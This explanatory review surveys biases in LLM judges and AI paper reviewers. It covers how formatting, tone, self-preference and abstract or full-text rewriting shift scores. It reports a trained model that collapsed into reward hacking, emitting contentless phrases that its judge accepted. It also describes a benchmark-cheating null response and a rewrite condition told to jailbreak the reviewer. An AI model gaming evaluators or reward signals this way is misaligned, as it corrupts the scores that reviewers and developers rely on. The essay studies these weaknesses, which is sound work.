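Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's study. The judges compared answers in plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold type. On the same kind of score, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and only +0.10 for GPT-4o.

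Formatted text can be easier to read, so some preference for it might be fair. Two people judged 30 of the pairs and preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models preferred it in 73 to 97% of the same pairs. The sample is small, but the gap is wide. Lukassen and colleagues did not test formatting, so their results don't show whether the 2026 models still have this preference.

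Fake citations now tend to make LLM judges less likely to choose an answer. Lukassen and colleagues had an LLM invent a book reference, a web address or a quotation from a famous person for each answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose answers with such citations more often, but the 2026 judges chose them much less often, by 32 to 39 percentage points when the citation was on the better answer. Some of the inventions were absurd, such as Nelson Mandela commenting on a quiz question about a bird leaving its nest, and a judge has good reason to distrust an answer that contains one. This test doesn't show whether real but irrelevant citations would help or hurt.

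Emotional tone is the only cue in the table that had a large effect on GPT-4o and has not weakened since. CALM used GPT-4-Turbo to rewrite answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone while keeping the conclusion. When the better answer had such a tone, the 2026 judges chose it 55 to 77 percentage points less often. This drop may overstate the bias, because both answers in each pair were correct and differed mainly in clarity, which an angry rewrite also affects. The wording of the particular rewrite explained 90% of the variation in changed verdicts. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none, so a number of them may have made the answer worse. The size of the true bias is unknown without human ratings of the same texts.

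Confident tone is closer to what an author would change in a paper, but there is less evidence on it. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) compared plain answers with versions containing boosters or hedges. The wording barely affected human judges, who were right 87.3% of the time for plain and boosted answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. The LLM judges of the time were affected more and tended to mark down hedged answers. Neither Soumik nor Lukassen and colleagues repeated this test on newer models.

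### Holding length and style constant

If LLM judges reward length, a chatbot can climb a ranking by writing more. Benchmark designers have tried to correct for this with regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. Soumik reports that Dubois and colleagues introduced one such correction, length-controlled win rates, in 2024 for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a chatbot's answers with those of a fixed reference model.

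In simplified form, let p be the probability that the judge prefers a chatbot's answer to the reference model's. The regression assumes

log[p / (1 − p)] = θ + βd,

where θ is the chatbot's strength, d is how much longer its answer is than the reference answer, in standard deviations, and β is the judge's taste for length. One chatbot's answers are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the reference answers, and this variation makes it possible to estimate β separately from θ. Setting d to zero then gives the win rate the chatbot would be expected to have if its answers were as long as the reference model's.

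Here is a made-up example with β = 0.8 and three chatbots, each writing at its own typical length:

| Chatbot | θ | d | Measured win rate | Win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.5 | 52% | 62% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 65% | 55% |
| C | −0.2 | 1.2 | 68% | 45% |

The ranking reverses, because Chatbot C came first only by writing long answers and A came last by writing short ones. Style control also adds terms for differences in the number of headings, lists and bold passages, and sets them to zero along with the length term.

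Like other statistical adjustments, the regression cannot separate a judge's preference for extra words from its preference for extra content. Soumik's study included 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was cut off, and the judges correctly chose the complete one in 88 to 100% of cases. In a real dataset, some of β would reflect judgments like these, so removing β would penalise thorough answers.

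The adjustment also doesn't correct for features that nobody thought to measure. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant response to every question. It reached an 86.5% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, another benchmark with an LLM judge.

### Answers with no content

The null model's response was designed to cheat the judge, so its success is probably closer to prompt injection than to a reward for polish. A later discovery is harder to dismiss this way because it happened by accident.

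In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe training a model to solve problems, using Qwen2.5-72B to judge whether each solution matched a reference answer. The training collapsed when the model stopped solving problems and wrote only short phrases announcing a solution, and the judge kept accepting them.

The team then tested ten contentless responses, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and generic opening phrases, on five sets of questions. The instructions told general-purpose judges to reject any solution that was unclear or incomplete. Averaged over all responses and question sets, the judges still accepted many of them:

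| Judge | Average acceptance | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did worst on blank spaces, which it accepted as answers to 57.7% of the problems in a competition mathematics set. It never accepted one on a set of general questions, so the failure is easy to miss.

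Ordinary validation would not have caught this failure either. On 500 normal answers, the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B agreed almost perfectly with those of human experts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A judge can therefore do very well on typical submissions and fail completely on unusual ones. This matters for screening because authors may tailor their submissions to the system that scores them.

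All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The task was also narrower than reviewing, because the judge only had to compare a final answer with a reference and output yes or no.

### Do judges favour their own writing?

LLM judges may favour text written by themselves or similar models. This self-preference would matter a great deal for AI reviewers and for hiring, where many submissions now come from the same models that screen them. It is also the most disputed of these biases, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

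One solution is to use tasks where a computer can check the answer. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models write programs and then judge whether each program passed specific tests. For programs that had in fact failed a test, they calculated

(rate at which the judge wrongly passes its own programs) / (rate at which it wrongly passes unrelated models' programs).

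A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1, including 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio sounds worse than it is because its verdicts were correct 97% of the time overall. It made few mistakes about other models' programs, and dividing by a very small number gives a large ratio.

Results varied more on other tasks. When the judges checked whether answers followed simple instructions, only two judges had a ratio significantly above 1. On medical conversations, GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, but Llama 4 Maverick was harsher on its own answers than on others' (0.7). GPT-5 overestimated its own performance there by about 4 points relative to a panel of judges, enough to change a close ranking.

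Even when answers can be checked, a high ratio does not necessarily mean that the judge recognises its own work. A model that misinterprets a problem when writing a program will probably misinterpret it again when judging, and so rate its own incorrect program as correct.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested a related objection, that judges choose almost at random on questions too hard for them. They took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of two and replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the alternative. If the judge favours the substitute just as often, its preference for its own answer is not evidence of self-preference.

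Much of the measured self-preference disappeared when the judges' treatment of their own wrong answers was compared with their treatment of other models' wrong answers. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of winning on average, but gave other models' wrong answers an even higher chance. Llama 4 Scout gave its own a 35.3% chance, 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models'. About half of the earlier findings reproduced in the study were no longer statistically significant. The rest remained significant, and in the Qwen2.5 family the excess grew with model size, from 4.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model to 11.9 for the 32-billion one on general chatbot questions. Most of the models tested are old by now, so the study is more informative about how to measure self-preference than about how much of it current systems have.

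Two other studies seem to contradict each other. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference when judges did not know who wrote a text, after controlling for quality and each judge's severity. Telling a judge that a text was its own or another model's did change the score of the same text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges did, and that revealing who wrote the answer reduced this effect by about 8%.

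The results may differ because the studies used different kinds of text. In the blind part of the first study, judges evaluated passages that models had selected but not written, while in the second, each model had written its own answers. Both results would make sense if judges respond to the style or content of their own writing, and labels have a separate effect that varies with the set-up. Nobody has tested this directly, but if it is right, removing authors' names from submissions would do little to reduce self-preference.

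### Training on human preferences

The most common explanation for a taste for style is that developers trained it into the models. To make a chatbot more helpful, they show people pairs of answers and record which one each person prefers. They then fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score r so that

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(a) − r(b)])),

and train the chatbot to write answers with high scores. If people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the reward model will learn to score it about 0.4 higher, because log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4. That is a weak preference, but the chatbot has a reason to write longer answers every time, and training can turn a slight human tendency into a strong habit. Something similar might explain why people preferred markdown in 57% of Soumik's pairs while most of the models did so far more often.

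The first half of this account has decent support. Lukassen and colleagues note that earlier work found reward models favour longer answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) links several such biases to the training data. It also reduces them by adding training examples that target the unwanted features, which indicates that the data are at least part of the cause.

The second half is more speculative, because a reward model is not an LLM judge and learning to write in a certain style is different from learning to reward it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the data used in a judge's later training stages affect its self-preference, which is some evidence for a connection. But the companies behind the leading models do not publish their training data, so outsiders can't determine why padding stopped working or why markdown worked until at least recently.

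A comparison within one model family suggests that these later stages can matter a lot. Perplexity Decider and Clef, both built on Qwen3.8-27B, are typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing an explanation. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen changed 6 of 100 verdicts beyond chance, while the two derived models changed 26 and 27. Lukassen and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the additional training, the different request format or the missing explanation.

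### Familiar text

Another explanation is that judges give higher scores to text they find probable. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. A text whose tokens each had a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and less predictable text has a higher value. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, so this idea would account for self-preference without any recognition of authorship. It would also predict an advantage for conventional, fluent prose over unusual prose with the same content.

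*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites three studies from 2024 that connect perplexity, familiarity or likelihood to biased evaluation. The evidence is mostly correlational, and probable text also tends to be clear and free of errors, which are good reasons for a higher score.

*Self- and Other-Labels* argues against familiarity as the explanation, because each judge should have found its own selections the most familiar, yet it did not favour them. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the judges had chosen the passages but not written them, and the differences in perplexity may have been small. The paper argues more convincingly that familiarity cannot explain why a label changes the score of an identical text. Familiarity therefore cannot be the full explanation, but it could still account for part of models' preference for their own writing. A convincing test would vary perplexity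 while holding clarity and correctness fixed, which is difficult.

### Weak checking of content

Perhaps judges rely on surface features because they don't check the content thoroughly. The contentless answers are the clearest evidence that checking can fail. Zhao and colleagues also found that removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference answer, cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty responses from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. On open-ended reasoning questions, acceptance fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. One conjecture is that a judge given the question works out the answer itself, finds that it matches the reference, and accepts the response without properly checking it.

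Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority vote over five runs did not reliably help. Doing so lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average acceptance from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter version's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Current models usually catch blatant nonsense. In one test, Lukassen and colleagues kept the better answer's correct result but replaced its reasoning with gibberish. One calculation of the price of a pen, for example, relied on unicorn horns and the riddle of the Sphinx. After correcting for chance, GPT-3.5 Turbo missed the problem in 35 of 100 cases, GPT-4o in 1 and the 2026 judges in 2 to 10. This is an easy test, because flaws in research papers are usually much harder to see.

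If weak checking is part of the cause, surface cues should matter most when the judge is unsure which text is better. Typed decision models give a probability with each verdict, so this can be tested. In most tests, cues flipped 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 and 3% of those above 0.9. Emotional tone and fake citations on the better answer were exceptions and flipped even confident verdicts. Ordinary LLM judges don't report such probabilities, but the 2026 judges changed their verdicts on largely the same prompts. If AI reviewers behave similarly, presentation will matter most for papers near an acceptance threshold.

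## How far can rewriting alone raise a paper's AI review score?

On average, rewriting a paper raises its AI review score by 0.25 to 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. Most of the difference between these averages comes from how much effort goes into the rewriting. Individual papers vary much more, with a few gaining three points and some scoring lower than before.

Yang and colleagues had three AI reviewers rate 64 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025. The papers that ICLR had accepted scored 0.9 to 1.2 points higher on average than the ones it had rejected. So a rewrite that adds a full point raises a paper's score by about the difference between a typical rejected paper and a typical accepted one, at least with these reviewers.

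Four experiments cover the range, from a few typos to eight rounds of revision.

### Typos, synonyms and biblical English

In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the smallest edits. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1 as AI reviewers, and their main dataset had 523 ICLR papers from 2020 to 2023. Software made one of five kinds of change to selected passages: misspellings, stray punctuation, two types of word substitution, or rephrasing in the style of the Bible. It tried many variants of each paper and kept the one that scored best.

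The success rates were between 71 and 92%, depending on the edit and the model, and between 70 and 95% on a second set of papers from ICLR 2017. These are the highest rates in any of the four experiments but also the least informative, because a small increase counted as a success. The AI reviewer scored each paper from 1 to 10 on eight aspects, such as originality and clarity, and an attack succeeded if the total rose by at least one point. On the main dataset, the total rose by an average of 2.4 to 4.7 points out of 80, or only 0.3 to 0.6 points per aspect.

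Much of this rise could be luck. The search queried the model 25 to 69 times per paper on average, and Tzu-Ling Lin and colleagues don't describe reviewing the winning version again. Suppose the total for an unchanged paper varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of 50 totals would then be about 3.4 points above the average, even if the edits had no effect. The study's significance tests don't rule this out, because they compare the original score with the winning version's score from the search.

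Very different rewrites also produced suspiciously similar gains. Misspellings changed less than 1% of the characters in the affected sentences and raised the total by 2.6 to 4.4 points, while the biblical style replaced most of the wording and raised it by 2.9 to 4.7 points. Picking the best of many noisy scores would produce this pattern, but it may not be the full explanation, since the biblical style got its slightly larger gains with about half as many queries.

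Some of the edits also changed the substance. One word substitution turned "implicit" relation discovery into "explicit", which is a different claim. Readers could easily miss this, because graduate students who compared an original paper with a version containing substitutions of this type picked out the altered one only half the time, no better than guessing. I would therefore put little weight on this experiment as a measure of what authors can gain from rewriting alone.

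### One automatic rewrite

Baumann and colleagues chose 60 ICLR 2026 papers at random and had an LLM rewrite each one once, with no human checking the result. The LLM was given the paper's full source text and an AI review of it. Review scores rose by an average of 0.45 across 24 combinations of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three AI reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5). The change was statistically significant in nearly every combination. Rewriting a paper cost about $0.25.

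This average is easier to trust than the figures for typos and synonyms. Each combination produced only one rewrite per paper, so the average isn't inflated by picking the highest of several noisy scores. The papers were also drawn at random, so the sample wasn't full of papers whose first scores were low by chance. If anything, the scores had limited room to rise, because GPT reviewers already gave the papers an average of 7.3 and Claude reviewers 6.1, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers.

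GPT-5.4 was the more effective rewriter with all three reviewers. The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than the Claude reviewer did, which Baumann and colleagues connect to self-preference. But both rewriters were GPT models, so the results don't rule out that GPT reviewers are easier to sway, whoever does the rewriting. Adding Claude as a rewriter would have helped separate these explanations.

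The rewriter could respond to the review's complaints, expand the discussion of existing results and cite more papers, but it couldn't run experiments. One of the four sets of instructions told it to jailbreak the AI reviewer (get around the reviewer's own instructions), which is closer to prompt injection than to editing. That set alone can't explain the overall result, because the gains were significant in nearly all combinations.

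The rewrites also made the papers more alike. The average embedding similarity between two papers' abstracts and introductions rose from 0.497 to 0.529. Baumann and colleagues worry that widespread rewriting would push scientific prose towards whatever style AI reviewers reward.

### A new abstract and nothing else

Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, showed early on that an author might not need to change the body of a paper to raise its score. The method repeatedly paraphrases the abstract, guided by the AI reviewer's scores. This takes a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues report 32 steps, with eight candidate abstracts per step, and more than two thousand model calls per paper.

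Lin Li and colleagues cut the cost to about $1 and the time to about five minutes for a ten-page conference paper. They compared three kinds of new abstract: one that had to keep the exact meaning of the original, one that presented the contribution more strongly, and one that an LLM wrote from scratch with the help of a summary of the paper. The abstracts written from scratch worked best with both AI reviewers, GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and the margin was larger with GPT 5.4 Mini.

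With the best of three new abstracts, about 38% of the 80 rejected conference papers got a significantly higher rating, and those papers gained 1.31 points on average with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT. The study also reports that more than 60% of papers had at least a slightly higher mean rating, but this is weak evidence, because even if the original and the three new abstracts were equally good, at least one new abstract would be rated above the original about three-quarters of the time, ignoring ties.

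Clear rejections gained the most. The attack succeeded on more than 50% of papers with an original AI rating below 4, and raised their ratings by at least 1.25 points when it worked. For borderline papers, rated from 4 to 7, it succeeded less than 30% of the time and the gain was around 0.75 points. Regression to the mean probably explains little of this difference, but papers near the bottom of the scale have more room to rise. The result is a little surprising because LLM judges of short answers are easiest to sway when they are unsure, which would suggest larger gains for borderline papers.

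Fresh and meaning-preserving abstracts succeeded more often on human-written papers than on AI-written ones. Lin Li and colleagues suggest that AI-written papers may already be close to the style AI reviewers prefer.

The evidence for journals is much thinner. Lin Li and colleagues tested new abstracts for 20 medical papers from *Nature Communications*, using reviewing instructions modelled on the journal's. The success rate was 20% (four papers) with Gemini 3 Flash, for an average gain of 0.66 points, and 5% (one paper) with GPT 5.4 Mini, for a gain of 1 point. A test at p < 0.05 would be expected to flag one paper in 20 by chance, so the GPT 5.4 Mini result may be due to chance. Gemini's four successes are harder to dismiss, since chance would produce that many less than 2% of the time.

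Lin Li and colleagues think the journal papers' scores may have been harder to inflate because the papers are longer, so the abstract makes up 1.5% of the text instead of 3.5%. This is plausible, but these papers had also passed peer review, came mostly from a different field and were scored with a different rubric, and any of these differences could have contributed.

### Which scores went up

In the successful cases, scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation. Better writing should have the opposite effect, because a new abstract can make a paper clearer without making its experiments sounder. But presentation scores may have started higher and had less room to rise.

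Lin Li and colleagues also measured the abstracts' fluency by their perplexity, meaning how unpredictable the text was to GPT-2 XL, an old and fairly small language model. By this measure, the fresh abstracts were slightly less fluent than the originals, and the other two kinds showed no obvious change. The team concludes that the gains don't come from smoother prose.

Perplexity is a poor measure of clarity, though. An abstract that names a specific method and gives exact numbers can be harder to predict but easier to understand. The result is also weak evidence about whether AI reviewers favour text that is familiar to them, because GPT-2 XL's predictions may be quite different from those of a 2026 model. The rise in soundness scores is stronger evidence that something other than clarity affects the reviews.

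### Eight rounds of revision

In the most extensive attempt, Yang and colleagues collected more than 500 unpublished preprints on machine learning, computer vision and language processing, and removed those with very low or very high AI scores. An LLM then revised each remaining paper for up to eight rounds. After each round, the same model wrote three new reviews, and the next round built on the revision only if the reviews had improved.

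| AI reviewer | Original rating | Final rating | Mean gain | Papers gaining at least one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | +1.47 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | +1.24 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | +0.91 | 58.4% |

The averages across the three reviewers are +1.21 points and 75.1%. The gain is larger than the gap between accepted and rejected papers in the calibration test for both Claude models, but somewhat smaller than that gap for GPT-5-mini.

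The mean gain is a more useful measure than the success rate, which looks more impressive than it is because the ICLR scale is coarse. The scale's labelled ratings are 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. If a paper has three ratings of 3 and one of them becomes a 6, its average rises by a full point.

Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds of rewriting. For papers with real gaps in their experiments, such as results on only one dataset, ratings levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5, near the border between rejection and acceptance. So the AI reviewers still penalized missing experiments to some extent, however well the rewriter described the rest.

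### Comparing the methods on the same papers

It is tempting to rank the four experiments by their success rates, which would put typos and synonyms near the top and new abstracts at the bottom. The rates count different things:

| Type of rewriting | What counts as a success | Success rate | Mean gain over all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, synonyms, style | Total of eight scores rises by at least 1 | 71–92% | 0.3–0.6 per score |
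| One full rewrite | No threshold | not applicable | 0.45 |
| New abstract | Higher mean of eight reviews, p < 0.05 | about 38% | roughly 0.3–0.5 |
| Repeated revision | Mean of three reviews rises by at least 1 | 75.1% | 1.21 |

The mean gain for new abstracts assumes that the unsuccessful papers' ratings didn't change. The gains are only roughly comparable because the papers and reviewers differ. For example, rejected papers and middling preprints have more room to rise than a random sample with an average score of 7.

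Yang and colleagues provide the only direct comparison. On a subset of their papers, they ran their own versions of Baumann and colleagues' single rewrite and Kaneko's abstract search. They also tested a simpler form of repeated revision, with the same number of rounds and reviews but a fixed list of edits that didn't adapt to the feedback.

| Method | Gain, Sonnet 4 | Success, Sonnet 4 | Gain, Sonnet 4.5 | Success, Sonnet 4.5 |
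|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full rewrite | +0.33 | 30.0% | +0.25 | 28.3% |
| Repeated rewriting of the abstract | +0.46 | 36.7% | +0.27 | 30.0% |
| Repeated revision, fixed edits | +0.90 | 53.3% | +0.55 | 41.7% |
| Repeated revision, adapted to the reviews | +1.53 | 86.7% | +1.02 | 73.3% |

Repeatedly revising the whole paper raised its review score about twice as much as repeatedly rewriting the abstract. Adapting the edits to the reviews added roughly another half a point, which is more than luck in picking the best version could explain.

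The comparison probably understates how well the two rival methods can perform. Yang and colleagues gave the abstract search 24 candidates per paper instead of the 256 in Kaneko's design. The single rewrites came from the two Claude Sonnet models, while Baumann and colleagues got their best results from GPT-5.4. Still, the methods rank in the same order with both reviewers, and the gaps between them are large.

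### More praise, but not always less criticism

Yang and colleagues had an LLM judge compare the written reviews from each round with those of the original paper. Praise for the paper's strengths increased in 86.1% of rounds. Criticism became milder in 68.4% and harsher in 31.6%. In 18.4% of rounds, the reviews contained both stronger praise and harsher criticism. Even when the overall rating rose, criticism had become harsher in 15.8% of rounds.

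Yang and colleagues describe AI reviewers as easier to impress than to convince, which fits the data. They also say that attempts to remove criticism often backfire, but that claim needs a control, because two sets of reviews of an unchanged paper would also differ, and the second set would be harsher about half the time. The reported rate of 31.6% is lower than that, so it doesn't show that the edits provoked criticism. Criticism was harder to remove, which may be to the reviewers' credit, since the rewriting hadn't fixed the experiments.

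The judge seems adequate for this purpose. Given pairs of human reviews with clearly different ratings, it identified the harsher review in 93 to 97% of cases and the one with more praise in 85 to 94%. Yang and colleagues write that the judge was a separate model from the reviewer and the rewriter, but their appendix lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge in every run, including those where it also filled the other two roles.

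For example, one paper proposed a way to measure how well a simplified representation of data preserves information, and tested it on two datasets with five methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the paper 3 (reject) before revision and 6 after. Its scores for soundness, presentation and contribution each rose from 2 to 3 on a four-point scale.

The original review listed the use of only two datasets as a weakness. The revised paper described the same two datasets as complementary, and the new review repeated that description as a strength, while keeping a milder version of the criticism. Of the six original criticisms, three disappeared and three became milder. The new review added two criticisms, both about limitations that the revised paper itself mentioned.

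This looks bad for the reviewer, which apparently took the paper's description of itself at face value. But the case is less clear than Yang and colleagues suggest. They say the science did not change at all, yet this paper's revision added the missing analysis of computational requirements. A human reviewer might have dropped that complaint too.

### Reframing and polishing

Yang and colleagues also recorded which kinds of edits appeared in successful rounds. Overall, 30.8% of rounds produced a new best version. The rate was 49.3% for rounds that repositioned the paper relative to earlier work and 44.9% for rounds that expanded the discussion of its results. Rounds with local polishing of the prose (27.8%) or better table formatting (29.8%) were slightly below the overall rate.

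The difference is informative but doesn't establish cause, because the rewriter combined several edits in a round and chose them in response to the reviews. An edit's record therefore partly reflects when the rewriter used it and which other edits it was combined with. The two groups' shares also overlap. Yang and colleagues class removing self-deprecating words as a surface edit, but its share was 40.0%, higher than for reworking the abstract (37.4%) or strengthening the list of contributions (36.8%).

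An expanded discussion is also the edit most likely to add substance. A new comparison of methods, based on results already in the paper, could be a real improvement. Reframing raised scores more than polishing did, which suggests that AI reviewers don't simply reward fluent prose, but it is unclear how much of the gain from reframing was deserved.

### Do the gains carry over to another reviewer?

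Authors usually don't know which model will review their paper, so a gain that depends on one particular reviewer would be of limited use. Yang and colleagues took papers revised for one model and had the other two review them:

| Revised for | Gain with Sonnet 4 | Gain with Sonnet 4.5 | Gain with GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.27 | +1.07 | +0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.93 | +1.20 | +0.67 |
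| GPT-5-mini | +0.93 | +0.13 | +0.80 |

The average gain was 1.42 points when the reviewer matched the rewriter and 0.88 when it didn't, so about 60% of the gain carried over. That share varied a lot between models. Revisions made for GPT-5-mini barely raised Sonnet 4.5's scores, but Sonnet 4 gave papers revised for Sonnet 4.5 a larger boost than Sonnet 4.5 did, which suggests that Sonnet 4 is easier to sway.

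This test also avoids the doubt about whether Yang and colleagues reviewed the winning versions afresh. Its ratings come from a different model and weren't used to select those versions, so luck in the search can't have inflated them. The 0.88 points are therefore good evidence that the revisions had a real effect. They aren't a reliable estimate for papers in general, because this subset responded unusually well. Sonnet 4's matched gain was 2.27 here and 1.47 in the full sample.

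The gains also held under other rubrics. Papers revised for Sonnet 4.5 under ICLR's guidelines gained 1.20 points on that ten-point scale. Under the NeurIPS and ICML guidelines, which use scales from 1 to 6, they gained 0.60 and 0.53 points. These gains equal 13%, 12% and 11% of the full range of their respective scales.

Lin Li and colleagues found that new abstracts worked less often when the reviewing model or its instructions changed, but that the gains among successful papers stayed about the same size. The steady gains offer an author limited reassurance, because a paper counts as a success only if its score rises by a statistically significant amount. Small rises rarely reach significance, so the average gain among successes will look large even if the typical effect has shrunk.

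### What more money buys

The whole process costs little compared with the value of a publication. Even the full eight rounds of revision require at most 27 AI reviews per paper, including the three reviews of the original.

Spending more on the search for a better abstract may raise the score further. Lin Li and colleagues took one paper for which the usual search had found no significantly better abstract, and gave it about 17 times the budget. The rating had already risen by half a point, and it rose by about one more. This is only one paper, but if the pattern holds, authors with more money would have an advantage.

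### Were the rewritten papers simply better?

The most serious objection to these experiments is that the higher scores may be deserved. Baumann and colleagues reply that their rewrites added no experiments, that the rewriting was aimed at the reviewer's preferences, and that authors who use unchecked rewrites risk misconduct. These are good reasons to discourage the practice, but they don't show that the rewritten papers were no clearer than the originals.

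The rise in soundness scores after rewriting only the abstract is the best evidence against the objection that the AI's higher scores were fair, and Yang and colleagues' data on polishing also count against it. The most direct test would be to have experts score both versions of each paper without knowing which was which, but none of the four experiments appears to have done this.

A related objection is that some of the full-text rewrites changed the content. Where Baumann and colleagues' rewrites introduced unsupported interpretations, this makes the AI reviewers look worse, because a careful reviewer should have lowered the score, yet scores rose on average.

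### Small and older reviewers

Most of the reviewer models in these experiments were small or are now old. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are several generations behind, and GPT-5-mini, GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash are the cheaper models in their families. Newer models have since surpassed even the strongest reviewers, which were GPT-5.4 in Baumann and colleagues' experiment, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Lin Li and colleagues' transfer tests.

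Better reviewers may be harder to sway. Rewriting raised scores less with Sonnet 4.5 as the reviewer than with Sonnet 4, although one pair of models is weak evidence. Better models also rewrite better, as GPT-5.4 did compared with GPT-5.1, so progress could help both reviewers and rewriters. The set-ups were also basic. Lin Li and colleagues ran their reviewers with little reasoning and gave them only the main text, and none of the four experiments tested a multi-stage system like AAAI's. The measured gains are therefore a reasonable guide to what rewriting can do against a cheap, simply prompted reviewer from 2025 or early 2026, but a much weaker guide to what it can do against the best system a conference could build today.

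## Do bold claims and confident wording count for more than fluent prose?

Yes, they do, at least among papers that already have competent English. Two controlled studies from 2026 changed one kind of wording at a time, and both found that AI reviewers' ratings depended much more on how strongly a paper stated its claims than on its vocabulary, its syntax or how native its English sounded. Much of the effect comes from cautious wording lowering ratings, and the evidence that bold wording raises them is weaker.

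Here is a made-up sentence in two versions:

- Cautious: "The results suggest that the filter may reduce errors, as the average error rate fell from 12% to 9% on three datasets."
- Bold: "The results clearly demonstrate that the filter reduces errors, as the average error rate fell from 12% to 9% on three datasets."

The first has two hedges ("suggest", "may") and the second has two boosters ("clearly", "demonstrate"), but the evidence is the same. A careful reviewer would ask the same questions about both, such as how many runs the averages cover.

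### Six features, changed in both directions

Ming Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite their 120 papers, strengthening or weakening one of six features at a time. Five AI reviewers rated every version. The study covers 4,200 manuscripts, including the originals and some further rewrites. The table shows the average change in overall rating from the original paper, across all reviewers, both rewriting models and two sets of reviewing instructions.

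| Feature | Stronger version | Weaker version | Change, stronger | Change, weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | More emphasis on reported comparisons | Less emphasis | +0.289 | −0.303 |
| Novelty stance | Assertive about claims and novelty | Cautious | +0.187 | −0.353 |
| Scope framing | Broader reach | Narrower reach | +0.136 | −0.289 |
| Contribution structure | Contributions signposted | Woven into the text | +0.192 | +0.049 |
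| Technical register | Formal | Plain | +0.142 | +0.034 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | Sophisticated | Simple | +0.017 | +0.006 |

For evidence framing and novelty stance, the ratings of a paper's two versions differed by more than half a point, about half the gap between accepted and rejected papers in Yang and colleagues' calibration test. The stronger version was also more likely to get a rating of 6 or higher, by 13 percentage points for evidence framing, 12 for novelty stance and 9 for scope. For each of these three features, the stronger version scored higher on more than 100 of the 120 papers, so a few unusual papers can't explain the result. The effect was no smaller for papers that human reviewers had rated highly.

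Vocabulary and syntax had almost no effect. Under standard instructions, the 95% confidence interval for the simpler version ran from −0.07 to +0.07, so the study would probably have detected an average effect larger than about a tenth of a point.

The exact order is less certain because the features overlap. A paper that emphasizes its comparisons more will usually also sound more confident about its novelty. Higher ratings are easiest to defend for evidence framing. The rewriter could change captions, tables and the discussion of results, which may have helped a reviewer find a comparison that was easy to miss in the original, whereas a more assertive statement of novelty would not help in this way.

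### GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5

The averages hide large differences between reviewers. This table shows the effect of novelty stance under standard instructions, averaged over the two rewriting models:

| AI reviewer | Assertive version | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +0.33 | −0.38 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | +0.25 | −0.40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +0.11 | −0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
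| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.11 | −0.48 |

GPT-5.5 was the least sensitive. If its ratings are about as noisy here as in the other study, neither of its two changes is clearly different from zero.

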